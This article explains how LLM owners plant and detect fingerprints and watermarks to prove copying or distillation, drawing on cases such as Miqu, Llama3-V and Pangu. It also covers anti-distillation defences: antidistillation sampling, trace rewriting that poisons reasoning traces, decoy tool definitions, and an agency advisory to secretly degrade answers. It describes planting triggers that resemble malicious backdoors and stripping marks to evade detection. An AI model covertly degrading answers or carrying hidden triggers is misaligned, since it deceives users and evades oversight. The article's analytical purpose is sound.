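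A watermark in maths answers should also pass to the student this way, but it failed at every share of maths, probably because there was too little data. Sander and colleagues, who showed that students inherit green-list watermarks, trained theirs on 100,000 answers.

### Deliberate suppression

An operator who knows that a model may carry an identifier can try to defeat it in ways other than retraining the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten published schemes, eight of which plant an identifier, and measured the share of the owner's checks that then failed. They assumed that the operator has the weights, knows the general method but not the owner's secret, and wants to keep the model useful to customers.

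| Scheme | Checks that failed |
|---|---|
| Six planted identifiers, including Chain & Hash, instructional fingerprinting and MergePrint | 100% |
| EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels | 94% |
| Watermark in one subject, from Gloaguen and colleagues | 65% |
| Two schemes that plant nothing, RoFL and ProFLingo | 100% |

The 65% refers to single questions, so an owner who pools 1,000 answers might still recognise the model from the remaining third. A determined operator can make most of the other identifiers useless, but owners can still use them to catch a company that copied a model without expecting anyone to check. If a suspect model doesn't give the planted responses, the owner learns very little, because an unrelated model and a carefully cleaned copy give the same result.

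### Fingerprints that nobody planted

A model also has recognisable traits that nobody planted. If you ask a chatbot many times for a random number between 1 and 100, it will favour some numbers, and another developer's chatbot will favour others. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), uses "fingerprint" only for these intrinsic traits and calls planted identifiers "watermarks". Many other papers do the reverse.

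An intrinsic fingerprint can't harm the model, because the owner changes nothing. An owner has to plant an identifier before release, so an intrinsic fingerprint is the only option for anyone who first suspects copying after the weights are out. Investigators have used intrinsic fingerprints in real disputes.

An investigator with access to the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the original's, or compare how the two networks react internally to the same text. Someone can disguise a copy by swapping two neurons along with all their connections, which rearranges the numbers in the file without changing the model's answers. HuRef, described in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), therefore compares quantities that such reordering leaves unchanged. According to that survey, fingerprints read from weights typically become weak after merging or distillation. A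 distilled student may never have shared any weights with its teacher.

Comparing models is harder when only their answers are available, because unrelated models learn from much of the same public text. If two models both name Paris as the capital of France, that is no evidence that they are related. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) deals with this by limiting the possible answers and looking for preferences peculiar to the owner's model. According to the same paper, an earlier method, TRAP, can identify an exact copy of the owner's model but misses fine-tuned or quantised copies. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) compares the probabilities behind the answers and finds that quantised copies stay closer to the original than fine-tuned or merged ones do.

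All these methods share a weakness in judging how likely a match would be if the suspect model had not been copied. The owner made no random choice from which to calculate that probability, so the investigator has to estimate it from how often unrelated models match, and the estimate is only as good as the sample of models. Two developers who started from the same free model, or bought the same training data, may produce models that resemble each other more than any pair in the sample.

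### Why weights can't report back

To check for any of these marks, the owner has to find the suspect service and query it, because the weights cannot send an alert when they are stolen. A weights file is a long list of numbers, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Separate software reads these numbers and combines them with the numbers that represent the prompt to calculate probabilities for the next token. Only software can instruct the operating system to open a network connection. If a thief runs the model privately and never lets outsiders use it, the owner cannot check for the marks.

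Unlike the weights, the software around them could contact a server. Some older file formats can run code when a program opens the file, and some published models come with their own loading scripts. Either could make the connection, as could the program that runs the model or a client such as Claude Code. Nobody has publicly documented a deployed model whose developer hid telemetry in its weights or its loading code. This is unsurprising for weights, but loading code is worth checking for each model. Users can read the scripts, choose a file format that holds only numbers and labels, or run the model on a machine with no network connection.

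Coding agents complicate this slightly, because their software carries out commands that the model writes. Someone could train a model to respond to a certain trigger by writing a command that sends a file to an outside server. The agent's software would still do the sending, so an operator can prevent it by restricting which commands the software can run and which servers it can reach.

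## Has a hidden identifier ever proved that a real model was copied?

No planted identifier has settled a publicly documented dispute over a copied model. The closest case was in 2024, when the French developer Mistral said a leaked model carried its watermark. In other well-known cases, the accusers relied on traits that nobody had planted, some of which were much better evidence than others.

### The watermark in Miqu

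In January 2024, an unknown model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, while others blamed an employee or a customer.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X on 31 January. In the post, reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

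Mensch didn't explain what the watermark was or whether it had helped Mistral find the source of the leak. If each customer's copy carried a different mark, checking the mark would have identified the customer. But Mistral could also have compared the leaked file with the ones it had sent out, or asked its customers. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user wondered whether quantisation had removed the mark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version, so the leaker may not have changed anything.

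The watermark also never had to convince a hostile party, because nobody else claimed to have made Miqu. Mensch's word was enough.

### Bamboo strips and a curve of weights

The strongest public evidence that a model was copied came from an ability its developers had not intended as an identifier. In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a free model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

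The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read characters on bamboo strips from China's Warring States period, more than 2,000 years ago. Llama3-V could read the characters too, although the team had scanned and labelled the training images itself and never published them.

The team then compared several models on 1,000 images of such characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87% of them, while other pairs of models built on Llama 3 had no answers in common. Llama3-V misread 236 characters and MiniCPM 194, and 182 of these errors were on the same images. If the errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been

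$$1{,}000\times 0.236\times 0.194\approx 46$$

Some characters are hard for any model to read, so an independently built model might have exceeded 46, but it would first have needed a way to learn the script. Distillation could explain the ability to read it only if the developers had asked MiniCPM about thousands of bamboo characters, which they had no obvious reason to do. Copied weights are a much better explanation. Two of the developers apologised and withdrew the model in June, so no court examined the evidence.

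The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 was less conclusive. A group using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both models' weights were public, so the group could compare them directly. It examined the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and measured how widely the mechanism's weights were spread around their average in each layer. Plotting this spread from the first layer to the last gave a curve for each model. The two curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 means that they have exactly the same shape.

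Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge and said it had developed Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips, not by further training another company's model. A developer on the project replied that the same method gave a correlation of 0.87 between Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-4B, models from two different companies. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that the team had copied Qwen models, but offered nothing that outsiders could check.

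Unrelated models can have similar curves, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and developers train most language models in similar ways. A correlation of 0.927 across dozens of layers is therefore much less surprising than it would be if each layer were an independent draw. To interpret the figure, an investigator would need to know how often unrelated models of the same size and design score above 0.927. HonestAGI also chose its measure after the models were available, and anyone who tries enough measures will find one that makes two models look related. The comparison justified asking Huawei for its training records, but it didn't show that Huawei had copied Qwen.

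### When a model calls itself Claude

Distillation is harder to prove because the student may share no weights with its teacher. Belanger, citing *The Washington Post*, described a February study from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found substantial evidence of distillation in most Chinese models. The description matches *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* by Lee, Zhou and colleagues (January 2025). That study tested models from 2024, so it can't confirm the accusations American companies made in 2026.

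Lee and Zhou's team asked eight models, four of them Chinese, 50 questions, such as which company had developed the model. They used a program called GPTFuzz to keep rewriting the surrounding prompt until a model departed from its usual answer. Another AI model then compared the answers with the facts. The "strict score" is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model or to come from that model's developer.

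DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each scored about 0.25. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus also looked suspicious, while ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. "Most Chinese models" therefore means three out of four in this test. Claude appeared in 32% of Qwen-Max's wrong answers. Some of these wrong answers began by declining to play a role, as Claude's own answers did.

When the researchers reviewed samples by hand, they agreed with at least 96% of the AI judge's positive strict verdicts. The models did give these answers, but they could have learned them in several ways.

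People post conversations with chatbots all over the web, and developers collect web pages to train new models. A model that has read thousands of pages in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude may continue a similar conversation in the same way, even if its developer never sent Claude a single request. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own results suggest that it matters:

| Model | Strict score before instruction training | Strict score after |
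|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |

Developers use instruction training to teach a raw model to behave as an assistant, including what to call itself. Before this training, Meta's model misidentified itself more often than either DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Max did. After it, Alibaba's model never misidentified itself in the test, although instruction training can't have changed the data the raw model had learned from.

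The test also did badly on a known case. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on material from OpenAI's GPT models, but Phi-4 usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. The test may therefore measure how carefully a developer cleaned up its model's answers about itself more than it measures distillation. The prompts also affected the results. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 when the researchers counted only wrong answers to prompts without identity-related keywords. They warn that some GPTFuzz templates push a model into role-playing.

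In their second test, an AI judge rated how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. Training a small Qwen model further on the test data raised its score, so distillation can produce a high score.

But models can also score as similar for other reasons. DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model into a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. On maths problems, that student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1, its teacher, and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. Google's Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, which nobody in the study identified as a student of OpenAI's, scored 4.43 against o1-preview. Because the test scored this pair higher than a known student and its teacher, its results can't be used to accuse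 anyone of copying.

Claude has made the same kind of mistake. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* discusses a rumour that began when Claude misidentified itself in Chinese. According to the article, the most likely cause is contaminated or limited Chinese training data, but a reseller could also advertise access to Opus 4.8 and forward the requests to Qwen. Neither explanation involves Anthropic copying Alibaba, and a fair investigator would have to rule out both before using the same kind of answer as evidence against a Chinese company.

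### The watermarks the Treasury Secretary described

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to announce much stronger evidence. He told Fox Business that the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, and threatened sanctions, according to MeriTalk. The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* quoted him as saying officials would look into the matter over the coming days or week.

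Bessent didn't name the models, the watermarks or the tests. Finding a keyed watermark in a Chinese model would be major evidence, but he may have used "watermark" loosely to mean familiar phrases or a model's wrong answers about its own identity. Anthropic had not yet announced its text watermark, but Google already used SynthID-Text in Gemini, so a real detection was possible. The day after Bessent spoke, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If officials had found OpenAI's watermark, Brockman either didn't know or wouldn't say so.

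Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model had prompted the latest accusations, attributed the model's performance to original improvements in its architecture, according to DW (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). That is an overstatement if it refers to everything American companies have published, but it is a fair answer to Bessent's remark about watermarks.

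Lee and colleagues looked for wrong identities and similar answers. Neither is a watermark, so their study does not corroborate Bessent, contrary to the argument in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). Lee and colleagues also prohibited the use of their research for attacks between competitors, but people have used it that way anyway.

### Claiming somebody else's model

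An identifier can mislead a court if the owner produces it only after the dispute begins. Suppose a dishonest company wants to claim a rival's model. It could type nonsense strings into the rival's service until one reliably produces the answer "Maple", then claim that it planted this string and answer in its own model two years ago and that the rival must have stolen the weights. If anyone asks to see the original, the company can train its own model that evening to give the same answer.

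If the company has access to the rival's weights, it can also search for strings that make the model give an answer the company has chosen. Such a match would prove nothing, however unlikely it seemed, because the company chose the question after learning how the model would respond.

An honest owner can guard against this suspicion by committing to the triggers in advance. The owner writes down the questions and responses, adds a long random number $r$, and calculates

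$$c = H(r \,\|\, \text{questions} \,\|\, \text{responses})$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and the double bars mean that one item follows another. The owner publishes the short result, $c$, somewhere that fixes its date, before releasing the model. Nobody can work out the triggers from $c$, and the random number prevents a rival from confirming a guess. In a later dispute the owner reveals the list and $r$, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that nothing has changed.

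Even with a dated commitment, a cheat could commit to a huge number of lists, wait for rivals to release their models, and reveal only a list that happened to match. In the worst case for Chain & Hash, the odds of three lucky matches are about 1 in 140,000, so someone who had committed to 140,000 lists could expect one to succeed. A computer can calculate that many hashes in less than a second. The owner should therefore commit to one list per model in a public register, where others can see how many lists the owner has filed.

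Revealing the whole list also lets the suspect block every trigger. An owner can avoid this by committing to each question separately and revealing only a few at a time, but it must fix the order beforehand so that it can't select those that happened to match by chance. Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold the list, ask the suspect model the questions and report the result. Both sides then have to trust the third party not to leak the triggers, and the suspect model's operator must not be able to recognise the third party's requests.

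Prior commitment also helps when two companies claim the same model. A thief can plant a second identifier in stolen weights, but the copy will then respond to both companies' triggers, while the true owner's original will respond only to the owner's. An examiner who tests both models and checks the dates can tell which came first.

### What a court would need

No publicly known court ruling has decided a copying case on a planted identifier or a text watermark. The closest ruling concerns an image filter that the video app Douyin introduced in June 2020, which turned people's faces into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later, Yiruike offered a very similar effect in its app B612. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin under unfair competition law rather than copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property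 Court* (2025).

*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing government body (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), calls the ruling in Douyin's case against Yiruike China's first final judgment to protect an AI model's structure and parameters. Technical experts compared the two companies' models and found that their structure, layer data and other core elements were very similar. The pictures the models produced also shared visual flaws. Yiruike said that an outside developer had built its model independently, but Yiruike couldn't produce adequate records of that work. The courts awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about a third of what it had asked for.

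According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court considered whether Yiruike could have had access to the model, how similar the models were, and whether there was evidence of independent development. It found direct use highly probable, which it treated as sufficient proof, and held that Yiruike had to bear the consequences of its missing records. The Beijing casebook adds that courts should still allow similarities that come from public technology or legitimate improvement.

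A planted identifier could help in such a case when the accused company keeps its model on its own servers. Strong matches might persuade a judge to order the company to hand over its weights and training records, which experts could compare directly. The owner would have to show that the answers came from the accused company's model, since a service can forward requests elsewhere. It would also need its dated commitment, and results from many unrelated models to estimate the method's error rate, which American federal judges, for example, can consider when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

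A match might still have an innocent explanation. Mistral built the model behind Miqu from Llama 2. If Meta had planted an identifier in Llama 2, Mistral's model could have inherited it, and a match would have shown only that Mistral had started from Meta's publicly released weights.

Proof of origin also does not settle the main legal question in a distillation case. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that an American trade-secret claim would depend on whether material extracted through distillation can be a trade secret and whether extracting it counts as misappropriation. A watermark could prove that a student model learned from Claude's answers, but Anthropic would still have to persuade the court that answers it had sold to customers were secret.

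## Do owners alter their answers to spoil copies, and who pays for it?

An owner can prove that a rival copied a model only after it has happened, and a court may still reject the claim. Detection also doesn't make the copy any worse. An owner can instead try to make copying less worthwhile by changing the model's answers so that they still serve a reader but teach less to a model trained on them. If this works, the rival pays for millions of answers and gets a poor model.

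The idea of altering answers to spoil copies predates chatbots. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists several early defences, including one that gave misleading outputs only for borderline cases. It concludes that they all involve a trade-off, because stronger changes do more harm to honest users, which makes such defences hard to use where quality matters.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning. The provider keeps a small proxy student and works out which change to its weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task. A small step of size ε in that direction produces a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider's program compares the two:

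$$\Delta_t=\frac{\log p_{\text{damaged}}(t)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{\varepsilon}$$

A positive value means that the damaged copy is more likely to write token $t$, so training on that token should make a student slightly more like the damaged copy. The program adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's score for each token, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The teacher then writes harmful tokens more often, but mostly ones it was already likely to write.

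Suppose the damage lowers the proxy's probability of "add" from 20% to 18% and raises that of "subtract" from 5% to 6%. The method will then favour "subtract". If the problem called for addition, this makes the teacher's own reasoning worse as well as the student's.

At equal teacher accuracy, students learned much less from these answers than from answers the teacher had written with more randomness. But altering the answers also makes the teacher less accurate. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tried three strengths of alteration on small Qwen models, and the teacher's accuracy fell by 10%, 30% and 86%. They think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

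Measuring accuracy also misses some of the harm. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could make a model switch languages partway through an English maths problem, or reach the right answer through reasoning full of meaningless fragments. A customer who reads the reasoning would notice, and so would a distiller. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a form of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts another party's training data but keeps it normal enough to escape notice.

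### Trace rewriting

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher answer normally and change the reasoning trace afterwards. The final answer has to stay correct, and the trace has to keep its meaning. If $S$ is a student trained on the original traces, $S'$ one trained on the rewritten traces, $T$ the teacher and $T'$ the teacher with rewriting, the aim is

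$$\mathrm{Acc}(S)-\mathrm{Acc}(S')>\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T')\le\epsilon$$

for a large $\delta$ and a small $\epsilon$. In words, the student should lose a lot of accuracy and the teacher hardly any.

In the simplest version, the provider tells a second language model to rewrite each trace so that it is less useful for training. In a more elaborate version, the provider searches for a better instruction, using an optimising model that generates new instructions from the earlier ones and their scores. To score an instruction, the provider uses it to rewrite a set of traces, trains several proxy students on the rewritten traces, and measures how much less accurate they are, on average, than students trained on the originals. The search takes a lot of compute, but the provider only has to do it once, before using the best instruction on live traffic.

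Ma and colleagues also tried rewriting with gradients, the calculations that show how a small change to an input affects a model's errors. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their program nudges the embeddings $E$ of a whole trace in repeated small steps:

$$E^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(E^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_E \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}})\right)$$

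Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ is the proxy's error on test questions after training on the altered trace, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every embedding within a distance $\epsilon$ of its starting value. At the end, the program replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. It never changes the final answer.

It takes a lot of computation to calculate how a change to the text will affect a student model after training. One variant needs less computation because it only makes the text harder for the current proxy model to predict. Another adds noise to the proxy's weights to avoid tailoring the text to a single proxy.

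The teacher in the main experiments was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, and the students were two Llama models and a Qwen model, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. All the methods reduced what students learned on two sets of maths problems, but the gradient methods reduced it clearly less than the plain instructions did. With the optimised instruction, student accuracy fell below 20% on both sets, a reduction of up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly.

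The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the easier problems and 22% on the harder ones, but the model that rewrote its reasoning had about 120 billion parameters, some 17 times as many as the teacher, and corrected the teacher's mistakes as it went. A company protecting its best model has no much stronger model to do this, and it would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace it wanted to spoil. The experiment shows that a strong model can spoil a weak model's reasoning for training without making its final answers worse, but not whether a frontier model could do the same to its own reasoning.

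Two attempts to get round the rewriting lowered the student's accuracy further. One paraphrased the traces, which destroyed more of their step-by-step structure, and the other used a training method that gives extra weight to the most informative steps. However, the paraphraser was a simple tool for rewording sentences. A distiller would more likely ask a capable model to rebuild the reasoning from the question and the correct answer, which would be a much harder test for the defence.

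### A watermark in the rewritten traces

The rewriting model can also insert a mark. Ma and colleagues had it add a secret statement of the form "trigger = target" to 10% of the traces. A student model trained on those traces learns the association, so the owner can later test for copying by putting the trigger in a question and checking the reply for the target. Unlike an ordinary planted identifier, this mark can reach a distilled copy because the owner puts the trigger in the answers.

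The table gives the share of tests that found the mark. The false-alarm figures are for the same starting models without training on the marked traces.

| Student | Found with 5 queries | Found with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 and 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

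The same few queries did not reveal a plain green list in either Llama student, which is unsurprising because earlier text-only tests needed thousands of answers. A suspect's operator would struggle to spot just five queries. But each false alarm rate comes from 100 trials with different prompts on a single model, so the rates are weak evidence of how other innocent models would respond.

The mark survived three attempts to remove it: paraphrasing, applying a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, and deleting three tokens on either side of every equals sign. All three also damaged the student, and the deletion did the most damage because equals signs are so common in maths. Ma and colleagues conclude that a distiller can't weaken the mark much without destroying the reasoning it wanted. But they assumed that the distiller doesn't know what the secret statement says. If one odd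 equation turned up in a tenth of 100,000 traces, a simple count of repeated phrases could well expose it, and the distiller could delete that equation and leave the rest.

An owner also can't get the full benefit of both spoiling and watermarking from the same answers, because spoiling works best when the student learns badly, while a watermark is meant to leave the student's accuracy intact.

### Does what helps a reader also help a student?

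A researcher may ask a model to prove a theorem because she needs the proof for her work, while a distiller may ask for the same proof as training material. Javaheri and colleagues use this example to argue that a provider can't leave out steps without harming both of them. They also argue that a provider that does this will lose business to competitors, because customers will choose a better model over a better-defended one.

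The usual reply is that some information is more useful for training than for reading. Someone who wants a bug fixed needs the fix and a short explanation, while a student model also benefits from the false starts, checks and corrections that led to the fix. Anthropic's comparison of full and summarised traces supports this. Trace rewriting seems to support it even more strongly, because the final answers stayed correct while the student models got much worse.

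Javaheri and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. Most tests of these defences measure the student immediately after distillation, but a serious competitor would then train it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues added this step for students of a teacher that used antidistillation sampling. Before reinforcement learning, the students trained on spoiled answers lagged behind one trained on clean answers. Afterwards, those from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with it, and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 86%.

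The explanation lies in what distillation contributes. A student that solves a hard problem in only 5% of its attempts looks useless on a normal test. But in 64 attempts it has a

$$1-0.95^{64}\approx 96\%$$

chance of solving the problem at least once, and reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to reward. A spoiled answer can therefore make a student unreliable and still give it enough for later training to build on.

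The same study found a similar result for summaries. A weak model expanded them into plausible full reasoning. Students trained on these reconstructions performed about as well as students trained on the real traces after both groups went through reinforcement learning. This held for traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The reconstructions could differ from the hidden reasoning as long as they taught the student something it could improve on.

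These students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in maths, so the results may not carry over to a frontier developer copying a coding agent. The tests also left out trace rewriting, which had a much larger effect than the weaker antidistillation settings. Still, a provider can't assume that a defence works because the student performs poorly right after distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) also found a defence to be fragile. It removed most of the student's gain from distillation against one kind of attacker, but failed against another who added a single token at the start.

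Some information matters more to someone copying a model than to most readers, and withholding it probably makes copying harder. The evidence that a provider can safely falsify the information it still gives out is much weaker.

### Hiding the size of a model

A provider can also alter its output to protect a fact about the model's design. Besides text, some services return the model's scores for possible next tokens. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed how to work out a commercial model's hidden dimension from such scores. This is the length of the list of numbers, $h$, that the model's last layer converts into scores. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the conversion is

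$$\text{scores}=Wh$$

where $W$ is a fixed table with one row per token and one column for each number in $h$. Whatever the prompt, the scores are a mixture of the same columns. If the hidden dimension is 4,096 and an outsider collects 5,000 full sets of scores, at most 4,096 of them can be independent, and the other 904 are combinations of those. Counting the independent sets gives the dimension.

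Adding random noise to every set makes all 5,000 look independent, but if the noise is small, 904 of them will still be almost redundant and the break will be easy to see. Large noise hides the break but changes which words the model writes. A green list that never changes doesn't solve the problem either, because it adds the same pattern to every set and the outsider just counts 4,097.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tested several methods, borrowed from watermarking, of disturbing the scores and found one that blocks the attack while keeping the model useful. This protects a trade secret about the architecture but does not prevent ordinary distillation, because a distiller who trains on the text doesn't need to know the teacher's dimensions.

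### What companies have built, and what the agencies advise

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The measures it described in October don't involve giving distillers worse answers.

Claude Code may have come closer to that. According to reports on its source code, which leaked in March 2026, the program could add decoy tool definitions to requests. A tool definition describes an action the model can ask the client to carry out, such as opening a file, and a decoy describes an action that isn't available. Anyone who recorded these sessions as training data would also collect the decoys, and a model trained on them might learn to call tools that don't exist. An honest user's answers need not change, but the extra definitions take up space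 in the prompt, and the model could occasionally try to use a decoy.

The reports also describe client attestation, which lets the program show Anthropic's servers that a request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. This helps with detection but doesn't spoil copies. It could expose a script that imitates Claude Code to get cheap subscription access, but a distiller who automates the real program would pass the check.

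Code like this shows that Anthropic's engineers built the functions, but not whether the company had switched them on, which accounts they applied to, or whether any copy ever learned a decoy. As with the marker in the date line, those answers are in records on Anthropic's servers.

The American government went further in a September advisory. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions for AI companies: better detection, "targeted response changes" and intelligence sharing. For the second, the agencies told companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to reduce what the distillers gain. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this the advisory's most striking recommendation in operational terms, and reported that the agencies want companies to do it in high-confidence cases, without telling the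 user.

The agencies have a sensible reason for preferring spoiled answers to a ban. A banned distiller knows at once that the provider has noticed and can move to a new account within hours, whereas one that receives spoiled answers may keep paying for them for weeks. Even the possibility of spoiled answers is a nuisance, because the distiller has to check everything it collects.

Distillers seem prepared to do that. The same advisory says that Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A distiller with hundreds of accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the answers, or include problems it already knows the answers to.

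Public debate over the advisory has mostly been about whether its accusations are true. The advice to alter answers has received far less attention, although it affects people who have not been accused of anything.

### The honest customer who can't tell

The university group that grades exam answers with Claude looks a lot like a distiller to the provider. Suppose it submits 10,000 answers and the model normally grades 95% of them correctly, leaving 500 mistakes. If the provider flags the group and uses an alteration that cuts accuracy by 10%, as the weakest setting in the antidistillation tests did, only 85.5% of the grades will be correct. The group will then get 1,450 wrong grades, 950 more than before.

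The group might detect the alteration by checking 50 grades by hand. It would expect two or three mistakes normally and about seven with the alteration. If it treated six or more mistakes as a warning, it would catch the change about three times in four. But it would then have to guess the cause, and would probably blame its own prompt or a difficult exam before suspecting that the provider had altered the answers on purpose. Many customers can't check at all, because they don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

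Trace rewriting wouldn't cause this problem if the group used only the grades, since the final answers stay correct. If the group also passed the model's explanations on to its students, they would receive text designed to be hard to learn from. Whether such text is also worse for people is an open question, since accuracy scores don't measure that.

Researchers who test models for safety or ability are especially at risk of being mistaken for distillers, because they send thousands of similar prompts, often from new accounts, and save the model's reasoning. If a provider made that mistake, the researchers would measure a weakened model and publish the wrong result for the real one.

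How often providers mislead honest customers depends on how sure they have to be before altering answers. In the earlier example, the odds that an account with three independent warning signs belonged to a distiller were eight to one, so altering answers for every such account would mislead one honest customer for every eight distillers. If the signs tended to occur together, it would mislead 50 honest customers for each distiller. So there is a large practical difference between the "suspected" attempts in the advisory's summary and the high-confidence cases that Hsiao describes.

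Even when a provider correctly identifies an account used for distillation, altering its answers can harm other people if the account belongs to a reseller. If distillation makes up 5% of the account's traffic, altering every answer spoils 19 answers for other people for every one that reaches the distiller. The programmer in Shanghai who uses such a reseller has broken Anthropic's rules, but a subtle fault in the code could also affect visitors to the website he is building, who have broken no rules.

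A wrongly blocked customer sees an error message and can complain or take the work elsewhere. If the provider secretly alters the answers instead, the customer pays full price with no sign that anything was changed. Without complaints, the provider loses its easiest way to discover that it has flagged the wrong people, and would have to audit the flagged accounts itself, using the same signals that led to the mistakes. Secrecy also affects customers who were never flagged. In June, some developers already suspected, without evidence, that Anthropic was giving certain users worse answers, and official advice to do so in secret makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

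Providers who suspect copying have less harmful options than altering answers. *Let Them Steal* describes a scheme that requires more computing work for each query, so an honest customer who triggers it loses time or money but still gets the right answer. A provider can also openly refuse to answer questions in a narrow field. Javaheri and colleagues point to safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering questions about cybersecurity, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that field. Honest security researchers are refused too, but they know it and can use something else.

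## Can outsiders exploit the hidden marks?

An owner who alters answers can harm honest customers by making mistakes. Outsiders who discover a hidden mark can also harm them by trying to use it for a purpose the owner never intended. No attack through an anti-copying mark in an AI product is publicly known. But researchers have forged text watermarks and built malicious triggers in experiments, and in 2005 a music company's hidden anti-copying software helped malware.

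### Planted identifiers and malicious triggers

An owner plants an identifier in much the same way as an attacker plants a malicious backdoor. The main difference is how the model responds to the trigger. An owner might make it output the phrase "Without a doubt", while an attacker might make it output a command that deletes files.

Suppose a bank scans a free model before using it and finds a nonsense string that makes the model reply "Without a doubt" almost every time. The developer says the string is its identifier. The bank can't easily check this claim, because the developer won't want to reveal its other triggers, and even a complete list wouldn't show that the model contains no more. The developer loses a user if the bank rejects the model, but if the bank gets used to accepting such explanations, an attacker can give the same one for a malicious trigger. This scenario is based on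 how triggers work, not on a reported incident.

A leaked identifier trigger only makes the model print a phrase, so it is much less dangerous than a malicious trigger. Somebody who learns it can find out which services run the model, block the trigger before the owner's next check, or train an unrelated model to respond to it, perhaps to support a false claim of ownership. They don't gain access to other users' conversations or the computer that runs the model.

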